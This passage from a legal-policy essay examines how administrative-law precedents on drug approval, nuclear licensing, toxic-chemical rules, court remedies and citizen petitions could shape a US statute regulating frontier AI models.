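Taking cost out of the first decision therefore left challengers with one fewer argument, but they could still attack the science. The Act also requires "substantial evidence" for a rule, and in *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) reads the ruling as applying a more rigorous test than the APA's. If Congress wanted AI rules to survive on thin evidence, it would have to write the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test into the law. It should also specify what the office has to judge. If the law required a risk finding for every use of a general-purpose model, the office could never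 finish. A finding for each model would be practical, although it might lead the office to restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

The same strict test can help the public when a statute orders an agency to act. For toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things, the 2016 law requires the EPA to reduce exposure as far as practicable. In *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decisions not to further regulate decaBDE, a flame retardant, in recycled goods, waste and sewage sludge. Because Congress had made action the default, the EPA had to justify not acting on those exposures.

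### Approval before sale

Drug makers have to justify a drug before they may sell it, and nuclear operators have to justify a plant before they may run it. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down a drug, the company must persuade a court that the refusal was unreasonable. Even if the company wins, the court normally sends the application back to the agency. The drug stays off the market in the meantime, whereas corded blinds stayed on sale throughout.

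The details of such a system matter, especially what happens when the agency does nothing. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a limit the agency could extend to 180. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for more data, which restarted the clock each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required proof that drugs work. Congress made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016. Before then, a company could start making one if the EPA did not act within 90 days. Now the EPA must reach a decision on each new chemical first, and companies often have to wait past the deadline for it.

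Delay can also lead to deaths. In a 1973 study of the 1962 law, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

An approval system also produces an official decision and a record, which the public lacks when a company releases an AI model without approval. The statute determines how much outsiders can do with them. The Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to anyone whose interest a reactor license may affect, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally presumes that people living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor qualify. Challengers must raise specific objections, and the applicant has the burden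 of proof. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that people whom the commission had not admitted as parties could not challenge a license in court. Outsiders get no comparable hearing on a drug, and the doctors who opposed mifepristone could not establish standing to sue.

If frontier AI models needed approval before release, the developer, rather than the agency, would have to overcome the lack of evidence about catastrophic risk. A drug company can run a trial on patients like those who will take the drug, but an AI developer has no equivalent test for a disaster that has never happened. The agency would therefore have to accept weaker proof or approve nothing.

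The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months. A review that long would postpone $5 billion in sales of a model that would earn $500 million a month, and the model might be out of date before anyone could buy it. Users would keep relying on older models, which may be less safe. Developers also change their models after release, so the law would have to define which changes need a new approval. If the law required approval only for sale, it would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used inside the company.

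Established developers would cope best. If an application cost $50 million, it would take 1% of a $5 billion budget but half of a $100 million one. The large company could also keep earning money from its approved models while a newcomer waited for approval. Exempting developers below a certain size would help small companies, but one of them could build a dangerous model.

An AI office would probably be short of staff, so it matters what the law says happens when the office doesn't decide in time. Suppose it could properly review ten models a year and received 25. Under a rule like the 1938 drug law, which let a drug be sold unless the agency objected by a deadline, 15 models would reach the market with little or no scrutiny. If the law instead treated a missed deadline as a refusal, those 15 would be blocked only because the office lacked staff. A time limit that the office could extend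 once, with published reasons, would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

Approval can also limit the right to sue for people who are later hurt. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that, under the statute's preemption clause, federal approval of a medical device blocked state-law damages claims over its safety. An AI licensing law with a similar clause might give the public a hearing before a system is released but prevent people from suing if it later injures them.

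### Evidence, remedies and time limits

Smaller changes in wording can also help a safety rule survive. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous under Superfund, the federal cleanup law. The law covers substances that "may present substantial danger". According to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, the court held that "may" requires only a possibility of such danger, though the risk has to be "serious and real, not hypothesized". The court also rejected a challenge to the EPA's cost-benefit analysis.

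An AI statute could use similar words and expressly allow the office to rely on a described route to disaster and a break-even calculation. OMB's circular already recommends such calculations, but courts do not have to follow it. Congress could stop the office from simply assuming a huge loss by requiring it to report results for several sizes of disaster and explain why it considers each one plausible. Judges could then reject a rule based on an invented catastrophe without demanding a probability that nobody has.

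Congress could also change the remedy. After *East Fork*, the limits on methylene chloride lapsed at once. Congress could instead tell courts to leave a flawed safety rule in force while the agency repairs it, as the Fifth Circuit did with the SEC's two reporting rules in 2025. Companies would then have to obey a rule that a court had found unlawful, perhaps for years. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit found fundamental flaws in an EPA rule on air pollution that crosses state lines, but left it in place to protect health. The replacement rule did not take effect until 2015.

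A deadline would limit that problem. The agency might have a year to fix its reasoning, after which the rule would lapse. The statute would also have to restrict stays, or companies could avoid complying as the window-blind manufacturers did. And Congress would need to define "safety rule" carefully, because the trucking rule that Public Citizen defeated in 2004 was officially a safety rule, yet keeping it in force helped the trucking companies.

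Interim rules would let an office act early and study the effects afterwards. The Labor Department can already issue an emergency workplace standard without public comment if workers face "grave danger", but it has to replace the standard within six months. In 1983 it used this power to cut workers' exposure to asbestos, estimating that the standard would save 80 lives in those six months. The Fifth Circuit struck the standard down in 1984, partly because it doubted an estimate that the public had had no chance to examine. Emergency powers therefore help little if the agency still has to prove its case in full.

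A more workable version for AI might be a two-year rule, issued after a comment period, that requires developers to report their compliance costs and test results. The office could then compare the industry's forecasts with actual costs.

Officials would learn much less about the benefits in two years. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 without the rule, the country would have a 99.8% chance of getting through two years without one. Two years without a catastrophe therefore could not show that the rule worked or that it was unnecessary. An automatic end date would protect companies from a rule that officials renew out of habit, but it would also give opponents a reason to stall until the rule expired.

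### Rights to petition and sue

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act gives the public an unusually strong right to ask for a rule. Anyone can petition the EPA to regulate a chemical, and the agency has 90 days to respond. If it refuses, the petitioner can sue and present evidence to a federal judge, who decides the question afresh. The petitioner has to show that the chemical more likely than not poses an unreasonable risk.

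The best-known petition, filed in 2016, asked the EPA to ban fluoride in drinking water. The agency refused, and Food & Water Watch and others sued. After two trials, a California judge ruled in September 2024 that the levels typical in American water posed an unreasonable risk, as Bergeson & Campbell recount, and ordered the EPA to act. On May 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out that decision without ruling on whether fluoride is dangerous, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*. That left the challengers with neither a rule nor a final answer ten years after the petition. The court held that the judge had wrongly taken over the presentation of evidence by "commandeering the case", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Order to Regulate Fluoride in Water Overturned on Appeal* (2026).

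The case also shows why people object to such rights. The judge had to decide on risk alone, so fluoride's dental benefits would have counted only later, when the EPA chose what to do. A single court could have started a national change that many health officials opposed, and the agency would have had to put it ahead of other work. Companies can also use section 21 to petition for the repeal of a rule.

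A petition right for AI would be more useful if it came with access to test results, because outsiders would otherwise have little evidence to show a judge. Petitioners would still need standing to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot create a concrete injury just by giving people a right to sue. Congress could let petitioners go to state courts, many of which have looser standing rules, but this would lead to conflicting decisions.

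A law could also give the public a right to particular documents. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue because they couldn't get information they believed the law required a political group to disclose. An AI law could require developers to publish risk assessments and let people sue for missing ones if they needed the information for a specific purpose, such as deciding whether to use a model at work. They would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. If they won, they would get the assessment, but the developer could keep selling the model.
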